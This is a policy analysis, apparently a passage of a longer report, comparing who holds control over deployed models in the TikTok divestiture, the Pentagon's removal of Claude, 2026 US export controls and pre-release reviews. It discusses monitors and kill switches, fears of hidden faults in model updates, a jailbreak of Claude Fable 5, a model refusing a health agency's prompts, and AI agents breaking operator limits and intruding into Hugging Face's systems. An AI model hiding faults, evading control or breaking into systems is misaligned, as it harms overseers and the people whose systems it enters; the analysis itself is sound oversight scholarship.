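The law gave the government its strongest sanction yet by barring app stores from offering TikTok or its updates after 19 January 2025. President Trump, who took office the next day, did not want to use it. Every few months he ordered the Justice Department not to penalise the companies that carried the app, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*. ByteDance therefore continued to own and develop TikTok for a year after the law required it to stop.

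In the hiding model's terms, *q*, the chance of a sanction after discovery, was low. The violation was public and the Supreme Court had upheld the penalty, yet the government did not impose it. It had no replacement operator, and shutting down the app would have cut off all its users at once. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the eventual deal as saving TikTok "from going dark". The threat of a shutdown did help to produce that deal, but the government's failure to carry it out gives some reason to doubt that a government would have shut down the app over a batch of unreviewed code.

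### The joint venture of January 2026

On 25 September 2025 Trump determined that a proposed joint venture was a "qualified divestiture", the law's term for an acceptable sale. Congress had left it to the president to decide whether this exit condition was met. The law firm Thompson Hine noted at the time that the framework agreement Trump relied on was not public.

The deal closed on 22 January 2026, almost 21 months after Biden signed the law. The venture's announcement, published by the investment firm Silver Lake as *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists the owners. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%, and eight other investors share the remaining 35.1%.

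According to a December 2025 staff memo, summarised in TechChannel News' *ByteDance partners Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX to run TikTok’s US app*, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to hold 30.1% of the venture, out of the 80.1% that ByteDance does not own. With ByteDance's own 19.9%, that makes exactly half. These investors need not vote with ByteDance, and some of them are American firms. But because they also own part of ByteDance, they lose money if the venture harms it, so the 80.1% is less independent of ByteDance than it sounds.

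The board has seven members, most of them American, and includes Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok worldwide. Under the terms Liedtke (2025) reported before the deal, ByteDance's one director would be kept off the security committee. The announcement names two other directors, from DXC Technology and MGX, in connection with that committee. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, came from USDS and TikTok and had given a declaration for TikTok in the court case. His security chief also came from USDS, on which the venture is built.

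ByteDance still owns the algorithm. The venture licenses it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), then retrains, tests and updates it on data from American users. In retraining, engineers keep a model's design but recalculate its numerical settings from new examples. This could remove a bias from the old examples, which a code review would miss. It would not remove a bias built into the design, such as a rule for what counts as an appealing video, unless the venture found the rule and was free to change it.

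The table compares the two arrangements. The column for Project Texas includes measures that TikTok carried out voluntarily.

| Power | Project Texas | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the algorithm | Running copy in Oracle's cloud; ByteDance kept the source code | Running copy in Oracle's cloud, under licence from ByteDance |
| Running it | USDS, wholly owned by ByteDance | The venture, 19.9% owned by ByteDance |
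| Changing it | ByteDance, with USDS and Oracle reviewing updates | The venture retrains and updates it; who writes new source code is not public |
| Deciding what people may post | TikTok set the rules; USDS approved promotion and demotion | The venture |
| Watching it | USDS, Oracle, other inspectors and government agencies | The venture, with Oracle's help; outside experts audit data security |
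| Stopping it | The government, on listed grounds | The announcement mentions no such government power |

Besides its shares and the licence, ByteDance keeps e-commerce, advertising and marketing, which TikTok's global business manages through its American companies. Those companies also manage "interoperability", the technical work that lets Americans see videos from abroad and people abroad see American ones. Fortune (2026) noted that the venture would continue to produce meaningful revenue for ByteDance and that the arrangement closely resembled the company's own earlier plan. Leaving the commercial features with ByteDance is odd, because the government had argued in court that they were a channel for Chinese influence that no code review would catch.

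### Did control move?

ByteDance has given up some control. Under the 2022 proposal, it would have owned the operator outright, and its executives could have instructed the operator's managers through the ordinary chain of command. Now outside investors control most of the board, and the venture has the final say on moderation. If ByteDance stopped cooperating, the venture would presumably still have a working copy of the algorithm on American machines.

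It is harder to say whether the venture could improve that copy of the algorithm. TikTok's witnesses had told the court that the American app depended on engineers and tools spread across the world. Either they overstated the dependence, or the venture still needs ByteDance's help. The licence, which is not public, would show which is true, since it must set out whether the venture can alter the design, whether it receives new versions and whether ByteDance can end the agreement.

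The 2022 draft agreement defined control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", through shares, a contract or any other means. This is a better test than the 20% limit on ownership, because a company can own a fifth of another and still control it by contract. Under the draft's definition, the sale has not settled whether ByteDance still has control.

The law banned any operational relationship between the new owners and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, and CBS News reported that the deal would likely raise doubts about whether it complied. Within a day, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked whether the deal kept China from influencing the algorithm. Democratic senator Ed Markey complained that the White House had given almost no details, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint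 venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*.

Oracle's position has also changed. Under Project Texas it was to host the service and inspect the code. It still does both, and the December memo gave it the job of auditing compliance. But Oracle now owns 15% of the company it audits and has an executive on that company's board. Comsat had a similar double role when it recommended contracts and then voted on them. If Oracle found a serious flaw in the algorithm, reporting it could lower the value of Oracle's own stake, though keeping quiet would also risk its reputation with other customers. The venture promises outside audits too, but the announcement includes them in its data privacy and cybersecurity programme. It includes no commitment to have anyone outside the venture and Oracle test what the algorithm recommends.

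In July 2026, a dispute over government phones reopened the question of who controls TikTok. An older law bans from federal devices any TikTok service "developed or provided" by ByteDance or a company it owns. Government lawyers concluded that the administration could use TikTok again. Masnick, Bode and Gellis, in *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, objected that ByteDance still owned 19.9% and that Americans were still using the same app as before. They concluded that the danger had been invented from the start. That does not follow, because an app can look the same to its users while different people control its updates. Their argument that the ban still applies is stronger, because ByteDance did develop the algorithm, regardless of who owns the company that now runs it.

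Moolenaar promised a public hearing "in the coming months" on the algorithm and the data. As far as the public record shows, no outside body had published a test of the retrained algorithm by October 2026. Researchers could run such a test without the licence or the source code by opening many accounts with the same viewing habits, in the United States and abroad, and comparing how often each saw videos on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. They would need the venture's records to explain any difference, because it could have innocent causes, such as different local tastes in the training data.

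## The Pentagon and Claude: removing a developer whose model is in use

ByteDance kept supplying TikTok's algorithm while others ran it. Similarly, Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and the department and its contractors ran it. In early 2026 the department decided to remove both Anthropic and Claude.

### From a contract clause to a ban

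Most public information about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

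In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials insisted that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which had always been in its terms with the department. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

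On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. That law, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and steer private industry towards goods it needs, such as steel or, during the COVID-19 pandemic, medical supplies. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Hegseth's threat went much further, because he would have used the law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

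Nobody has tested whether the Act allows such an order. An order to supply the existing Claude Gov without two contract clauses would have required no engineering, and would have been easier to defend than an order for a retrained model. jhallard, who claims no legal expertise, thinks it is unclear whether the government can force a company to make a new product at all, even a ventilator.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that his order had no legal basis. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days,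 until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each statute, and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while other agencies may still use it.

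### Who ran Claude on military systems

Anthropic delivered a finished model either to the department or to a *prime contractor*, the firm that holds the main contract for a larger system. Judge Lin's order does not name the contractor. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new version before the department approved it.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn declaration that the installed model then stayed as it was, and that Anthropic could not log in to it, alter it, shut it down or read what the department typed into it. He explained that a new version of Claude is a complete replacement rather than a patch of the kind ordinary software receives, and that the department could decline to install it. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

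| Power | Who had it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the model | Anthropic kept the original; a copy ran on military systems | Anthropic could not reach the copy |
| Running it | The department and its contractors | Anthropic could not interrupt them |
| Changing it | Anthropic, by training a replacement | The department decided whether to install it |
| Deciding who may use it, and for what | The department | The contract ruled out two uses, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that |
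| Watching it | The department | Anthropic could see neither prompts nor risk scores |
| Stopping it | The department | Anthropic could only withhold new versions |

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to an overseer running a frontier model itself. The arrangement had a predictable weakness in that nobody outside the department could check what it did with the model. If officials had broken the two restrictions, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a leak or a contractor. An Anthropic executive once asked a military software vendor about Claude's part in an operation. Officials later cited the question as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had told them that the company did not object to that use.

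### What each side told the courts

The government's case began with a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He repeated the claim in a declaration of 17 March, but a week later he filed another that left it out and discussed only the danger of new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

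Anthropic told both Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch" once Claude was in place, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company has an interest in customers believing this, but the government had just as strong an interest in disproving it, had possession of the systems and was auditing them for intrusions. The government offered the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California no evidence to the contrary, so the lack of a kill switch is one of the better-established facts in the dispute.

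Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander could hardly rely on that arrangement in combat. Still, it was a way to get permission under a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of withholding Claude if nobody called. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other say over operations.

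The remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Judge Lin answered that the department tested every version, including on its intended tasks, and chose when to install it. The government gave her no evidence that the tests would miss a planted fault. Testers learn only how a model responds to the prompts they try, so they might miss a well-hidden fault. But that applies to any developer's model, including whichever one replaced Claude, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of its kind.

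The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result largely because it applied a broader law. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague considered that manipulation, whatever the motive. They added that they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was the kind of risk Congress meant, according to Formosa Deportiva's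 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings are more compatible than their outcomes suggest, because Anthropic had no control over a copy already in use but a great deal over how the next version would behave. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sided with the Pentagon and argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He has a point about future versions and about the legal risk of breaking a contract, but his argument is weaker for a battle already under way, when Claude would have kept answering regardless of what Anthropic wanted. The public record does not establish whether Claude Gov itself refused either of the two disputed uses.

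### Why the removal took months

Anthropic could not switch Claude off, so the model could have kept running after the company left. The department needed a phase-out because it wanted to remove Claude too, and people and software had come to depend on the model. According to Fortune (2026), the six months were meant to prevent disruption to critical operations, and the military was reportedly using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran. Trade groups told Judge Lin that contractors would have to re-engineer products that relied on Claude.

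Civilian agencies, which had no such phase-out, moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury removed Claude from its systems within about a week. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The speed probably depended on how deeply each user had built Claude into other systems. Replacing a chat assistant is easy, but software that feeds a model's answers into military planning needs retesting with the new model.

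Trump and Hegseth both assumed that Anthropic would support Claude in the meantime. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would provide its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. The threat was odd, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the government was calling it a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying the military. A model that never changes requires little day-to-day work from its developer. Before the dispute, Anthropic mainly responded to the department's feedback and requests after delivery, and the public record does not show who handled those after March.

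Trump's six months ran out on 27 August, the day of Judge Lin's ruling, and the 180 days ended on 1 September. Neither date clearly ended the transition. In late September, ETV Bharat still reported that the Pentagon could continue the removal, and the department had not publicly confirmed that it was finished. The National Security Agency, part of the same department, was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Intelsat's members had also set an end date that the operator could not move, but they had planned who would take over.

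### Could a government do without the developer's staff?

The threat to use the Defense Production Act revived an older argument about *nationalisation*, the takeover of a private company by the state. The Cairo Review forecasts that the United States would begin with compulsory reporting, then require government permission for some training and releases, and then move to classified development and priority access to chips. It expects a full takeover only if those controls failed or after a crisis, partly because a takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution. Whether a takeover could work depends on whether the government wants to run the existing model, maintain it or train a better one.

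The evidence that an operator can manage without the developer is strongest for running an existing model. The department and its contractors ran Claude Gov for about a year before the dispute on systems Anthropic could not reach, so daily operation does not require the developer's staff. But that year doesn't show how long an operator could manage with no developer at all, because Anthropic was answering requests and training new versions throughout.

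Maintaining a model means correcting its faults and adapting it to new work, and an operator may need help with this. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. This is evidence that operators turn to the developer when a model refuses, though someone else might have been able to solve the problem.

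Outsiders often retrain models whose weights are public. Government engineers might be able to do the same with Claude if they had usable weights, suitable training software and enough tests to detect unintended changes. In jhallard's scenario, the developer objects that the government cannot specify the model it wants because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its abilities. That may be right, but the scenario is invented, and no government is known to have tried to retrain a seized frontier model.

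The disagreement is sharpest over training a successor. jhallard argues against seizure on the grounds that the written record at these companies leaves out much of what matters, because researchers make expensive choices under time pressure and some experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces through a change that the staff dislike. Three or four senior people leave within a month, others take over systems they barely understand, and work slows across the company. Investors then see a political risk and customers move to rivals, so the company loses the money for its next model and the user data that would have improved it. jhallard calls coercion self-defeating because the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

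Each step is plausible, but nobody has observed the whole sequence. The best real evidence comes from people moving between companies. Senior staff who left OpenAI founded Anthropic and built it into a leading developer, so much of the necessary knowledge evidently went with them. This supports the claim that a government could seize a company and still lose what made it valuable. It also suggests that a government able to attract a willing team would have less need to seize a company.

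The government may struggle to hire such a team with money alone, as Meta did. Many leading researchers are already rich, and some care deeply about how others use their work. In March, 38 AI workers at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of both companies. They are a tiny and self-selected group, but the government would need to recruit from the same companies.

Compulsion is another possible answer. jhallard notes that the government has leverage over the many researchers who depend on visas, though it could not make them try hard. The Pentagon dispute offers only a little evidence about whether compulsion would work. Hegseth's threats did not get Anthropic to give way by his deadline, but he never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows how the company or its staff would have responded to one. China has more power to compel its companies,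 but The Cairo Review predicts that it will prefer steering them to seizing them, for fear of driving away the engineers it needs.

Contractors have shown that they can run Claude, but not that they can train its successor. Most of the firms that could are Anthropic's rivals, and one of them, OpenAI, announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the ban. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. In the hiding model, a sanction is more likely when a replacement is available. Hegseth acted within three days of his ultimatum, whereas the government left the TikTok law unenforced for a year. But Anthropic had stated its terms openly, so the speed of the punishment is weak evidence of how an overseer would treat a developer that hid a fault.

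A government could also wait until automation makes these companies less dependent on their researchers. jhallard thinks this may be the most likely long-term outcome, but he admits nobody knows how far automation will go. A government that urgently needs a better model would still depend on the people who can build it now.

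## Government approval of who may use a model, June to October 2026

The Pentagon used Claude on machines that Anthropic could not access. In June 2026, the US government tried a different arrangement for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the companies kept running the models and officials decided who could use them.

The officials were worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities. Attackers can exploit such flaws before defenders repair them, so it matters who gets the model first. Anthropic limited access to about 200 organisations, including the US government, in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026).

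### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but refused hours beforehand. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how capable a model is at cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was still building was covered, and could give the government access to a covered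 model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would then choose the "trusted partners" who got early access.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the 30-day review before the public release. The order places it before the release to trusted partners and sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. A full review followed by two weeks with partners would take 44 days.

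The government argued that defenders should get a dangerous model before attackers do. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might need such tools. If they or the firms that protect them get a model a few weeks early, they can repair flaws before outsiders start looking. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticised the NSA's role but accepted that secrecy has a purpose, because a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

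Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer can stay out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the possible gaps, along with narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks. OpenAI said within days that it would take part, Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

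The order also bars anyone from reading its section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence. This limit applies only to that section. Another section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Only days before, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that limited its answers on cybersecurity. Some of those safeguards were lifted in Mythos 5, which was for the Glasswing partners.

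Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also builds its own models, then told officials about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting Fable 5 past its safeguards. Amazon went to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Anthropic got 90 minutes to take the models down, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

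The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when the foreigner is in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

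The directive allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers. Sorting users by nationality would have been hard with 90 minutes' notice. Many requests reach Claude through other companies' software, and Anthropic may have no way of knowing who made them.

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be the jailbreak, which it considered minor, and said that nobody had shown it a case that led to harm. Anthropic had reason to call the flaw minor because its product was suspended, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge how serious the flaw was. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, expressing concern about the administration's actions.

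The government lifted its restrictions in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June, citing "significant progress" and allowing it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which DW described as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had also added safeguards. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after Anthropic disabled it.

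Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). A Commerce Department spokesman said officials had worked diligently to protect security and American leadership in AI. The officials settled the matter faster than most regulators could have. But resolving it depended on Lutnick's own judgement, and nobody outside the talks knew what would satisfy him.

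In the hiding model's terms, the chance of a sanction after discovery (*q*) was high, but the chance of discovery (*p*) was doubtful. The government acted quickly, perhaps because it had little to lose by suspending the model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, whereas closing TikTok would have left its users without the service. But the government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. There is no public sign that its own testers had found the flaw, and the next flaw may go unnoticed by any company willing to report it.

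### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI was about to release three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, while Anthropic's were still suspended. At the end of June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a few trusted partners. Its statement, quoted in Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean OpenAI chose the partners and only sent officials a list.

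Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to reporters quoted by thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. This stronger account is probably closer to what happened, because Altman had little reason to exaggerate a limit on OpenAI's sales.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100. No one has published the criteria for choosing them. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

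An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Officials issued no public order. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, could find no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI could see the consequences of resisting in Anthropic's case, then in its second week. OpenAI accepted the preview but said it did not want this to become the long-term arrangement.

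The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that officials were responding to what the models could do. This somewhat weakens the suspicion that they were punishing Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. The companies still fared differently, since OpenAI negotiated before its launch and Anthropic lost a product customers were already using.

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that it would become a compulsory licence in practice. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that events had proved him right. He called the administration's security concerns legitimate and blamed people who had spent the previous year playing them down. But he objected that officials did not know what safeguards would satisfy them and would therefore keep saying no. Ball has a connection to OpenAI, and his essay carries a disclaimer that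 it does not give the company's views.

### What stayed with the companies

The government gained one of the six powers and part of another.

| Power | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | GPT-5.6, late June to 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the model | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Running it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Changing it | Anthropic, which added safeguards during the talks | OpenAI |
| Deciding who may use it | The Commerce Department | The government, customer by customer |
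| Watching it | Anthropic | OpenAI, after showing the government a preview |
| Stopping it | The Commerce Department gave the order and Anthropic carried it out | OpenAI, under pressure but no public order |

Both companies kept their weights, logs and training plans, which led Andrew Curran, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, to argue that the new policy was no victory for safety. He said that it slowed only the release of models, and that companies could still train them as fast as before, so the gap between what they had internally and what the public could use would widen. thezvi agreed that OpenAI would be working on its next model on the same schedule.

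The objection holds for GPT-5.6, since no known condition of the preview restricted how OpenAI's staff used the model. It is only partly true of Anthropic. The directive barred the company's foreign employees from using its two best models for up to eighteen days, though it did not stop American employees from using them. AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, so this may have disrupted research more than the loss of customers did, although Anthropic has not published how many employees were affected.

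Limits on release can also affect how much a developer can spend on new models. Ball pointed out that a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so a long delay leaves less money for the next one. A two-week delay would hardly matter. In the short run, a delay might even help internal work, because chips that are not serving customers can train models.

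How much the objection matters depends on the danger. If officials fear that foreign hackers will use a model through its public service, controlling who may use it directly addresses that danger. It helps much less if a spy steals the weights, an employee misuses the model, or the model breaks into other computers during a test. AI companies disclosed cyberattacks involving their own models during 2026, so the last danger is real.

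The government did address internal activity on 16 October, when the NSA and two civilian agencies published ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies advise developers to build ways to cut off an agent quickly and to expect agents to find any misconfigured control. They also warn about agents that copy model weights. But the practices are voluntary, and each company's leadership decides whether the risks are low enough to start or resume a training run.

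### Assessing models before anyone plans to release them

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, proposed instead that assessors regularly examine the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. She told Axios that companies have such strong reasons to launch quickly that anyone testing a model just before release will be under pressure to hurry.

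This answers much of Curran's objection, because assessors would see models that the public might not get for months. But if assessments happen every thirteen weeks and a company can finish a model at any point between them, the model will be in internal use for an average of six and a half weeks before it is assessed, and nearly thirteen at worst. Also requiring an assessment whenever a model passed some level of capability would shorten the wait, but someone would have to measure its capability during training.

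Toner's proposal also gives up leverage over companies. A company that wants to launch next week has a reason to answer an assessor's questions, but without a launch at stake, it can delay. Quarterly assessments would therefore probably have to be required by law, and somebody would need the power to restrict a model's internal use. Toner wants third-party audits combined with legal liability, and a technically capable agency that works closely with the companies. In June, shortly before the suspension, Dario Amodei had also called for mandatory audits and for a government power to block or reverse a deployment. His proposal, as Axios described it, would still not cover a dangerous model that its developer used only internally.

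Others want to shift more authority to the government. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, told Axios that whoever oversees AI companies has to be separate from them, and that the government should have the authority even though its abilities are currently limited. The government's limited abilities turned out to be a large part of the problem.

### A small centre without a director

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was the obvious body to carry out such assessments. By May it had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) doubted CAISI's independence from the industry, because CAISI described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

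The US centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. In April, officials hired a director and fired him within days. Ball wrote that the man had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody Ball knew in the administration had done. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since filled in. For much of the time after Mythos appeared, a stop-work order reportedly barred the staff from even communicating with other agencies.

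The centre also stopped publishing its assessments. De Mooy cites reports that the administration ordered this days after Trump signed the June order, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In the autumn, after the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the request to the Associated Press, whose story PBS News also ran as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared political staff would soften the findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked for the centre to receive more support.

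The government as a whole might still be able to assess a model. The June order gave the decision to the NSA, which has far more experience with hacking than CAISI, and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. The number of people the NSA has assigned to the work is not public. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under it. CAISI's agreements do cover biology, so its shortage of staff and money is more serious there.

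### A framework that outsiders could not read

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, the White House said it had finished the document, but it did not release the text or the testing metrics, or give a date for companies to start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The White House also would not say who had seen the document, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

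By September a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the AI review framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had read the rules, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. According to Ball, nobody, including the government, had known the requirements in June. Now the biggest developers had an advantage over smaller ones, who could not tell whether a planned model would need a review. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

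De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, and that some details should stay secret. She answers the secrecy argument by pointing out that export controls on encryption worked with published thresholds for decades. A company could look up the key length that brought its product under the rules, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. AI has no measure as convenient as key length. Computing power used in training is easy to count, but a developer can stay below a threshold and then raise a model's abilities with cheaper training afterwards. De Mooy would therefore use a public number only to decide which models get a closer look.

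She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and a time limit after which a developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific law. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November, would adopt a version of the time limit. Developers would have to give the NSA access before first releasing a model or after substantially changing it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations in order to deploy the model.

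Congress had not passed the bill by early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the administration was still relying on voluntary measures, and on 3 December it agreed on dates for internal controls and outside auditors with companies that had signed its September accord.

thezvi estimated that American models were roughly nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so a sixty-day review would cut the lead of publicly available models to about seven months. The bill addresses Ball's worry about an overseer that always says no by letting a developer deploy its model if the NSA misses the deadline. But if the agency had too few testers, it would let models through before it finished checking them.

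## OpenAI pauses, investigates and restarts its own training

The US government's reviews of June 2026 covered models that companies were about to release. A month later, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI ran the agents, led the investigation, chose what to shut down and decided when to restart. It kept all six powers throughout, although two outside organisations did a small part of the watching.

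### From the first warnings to the disclosure

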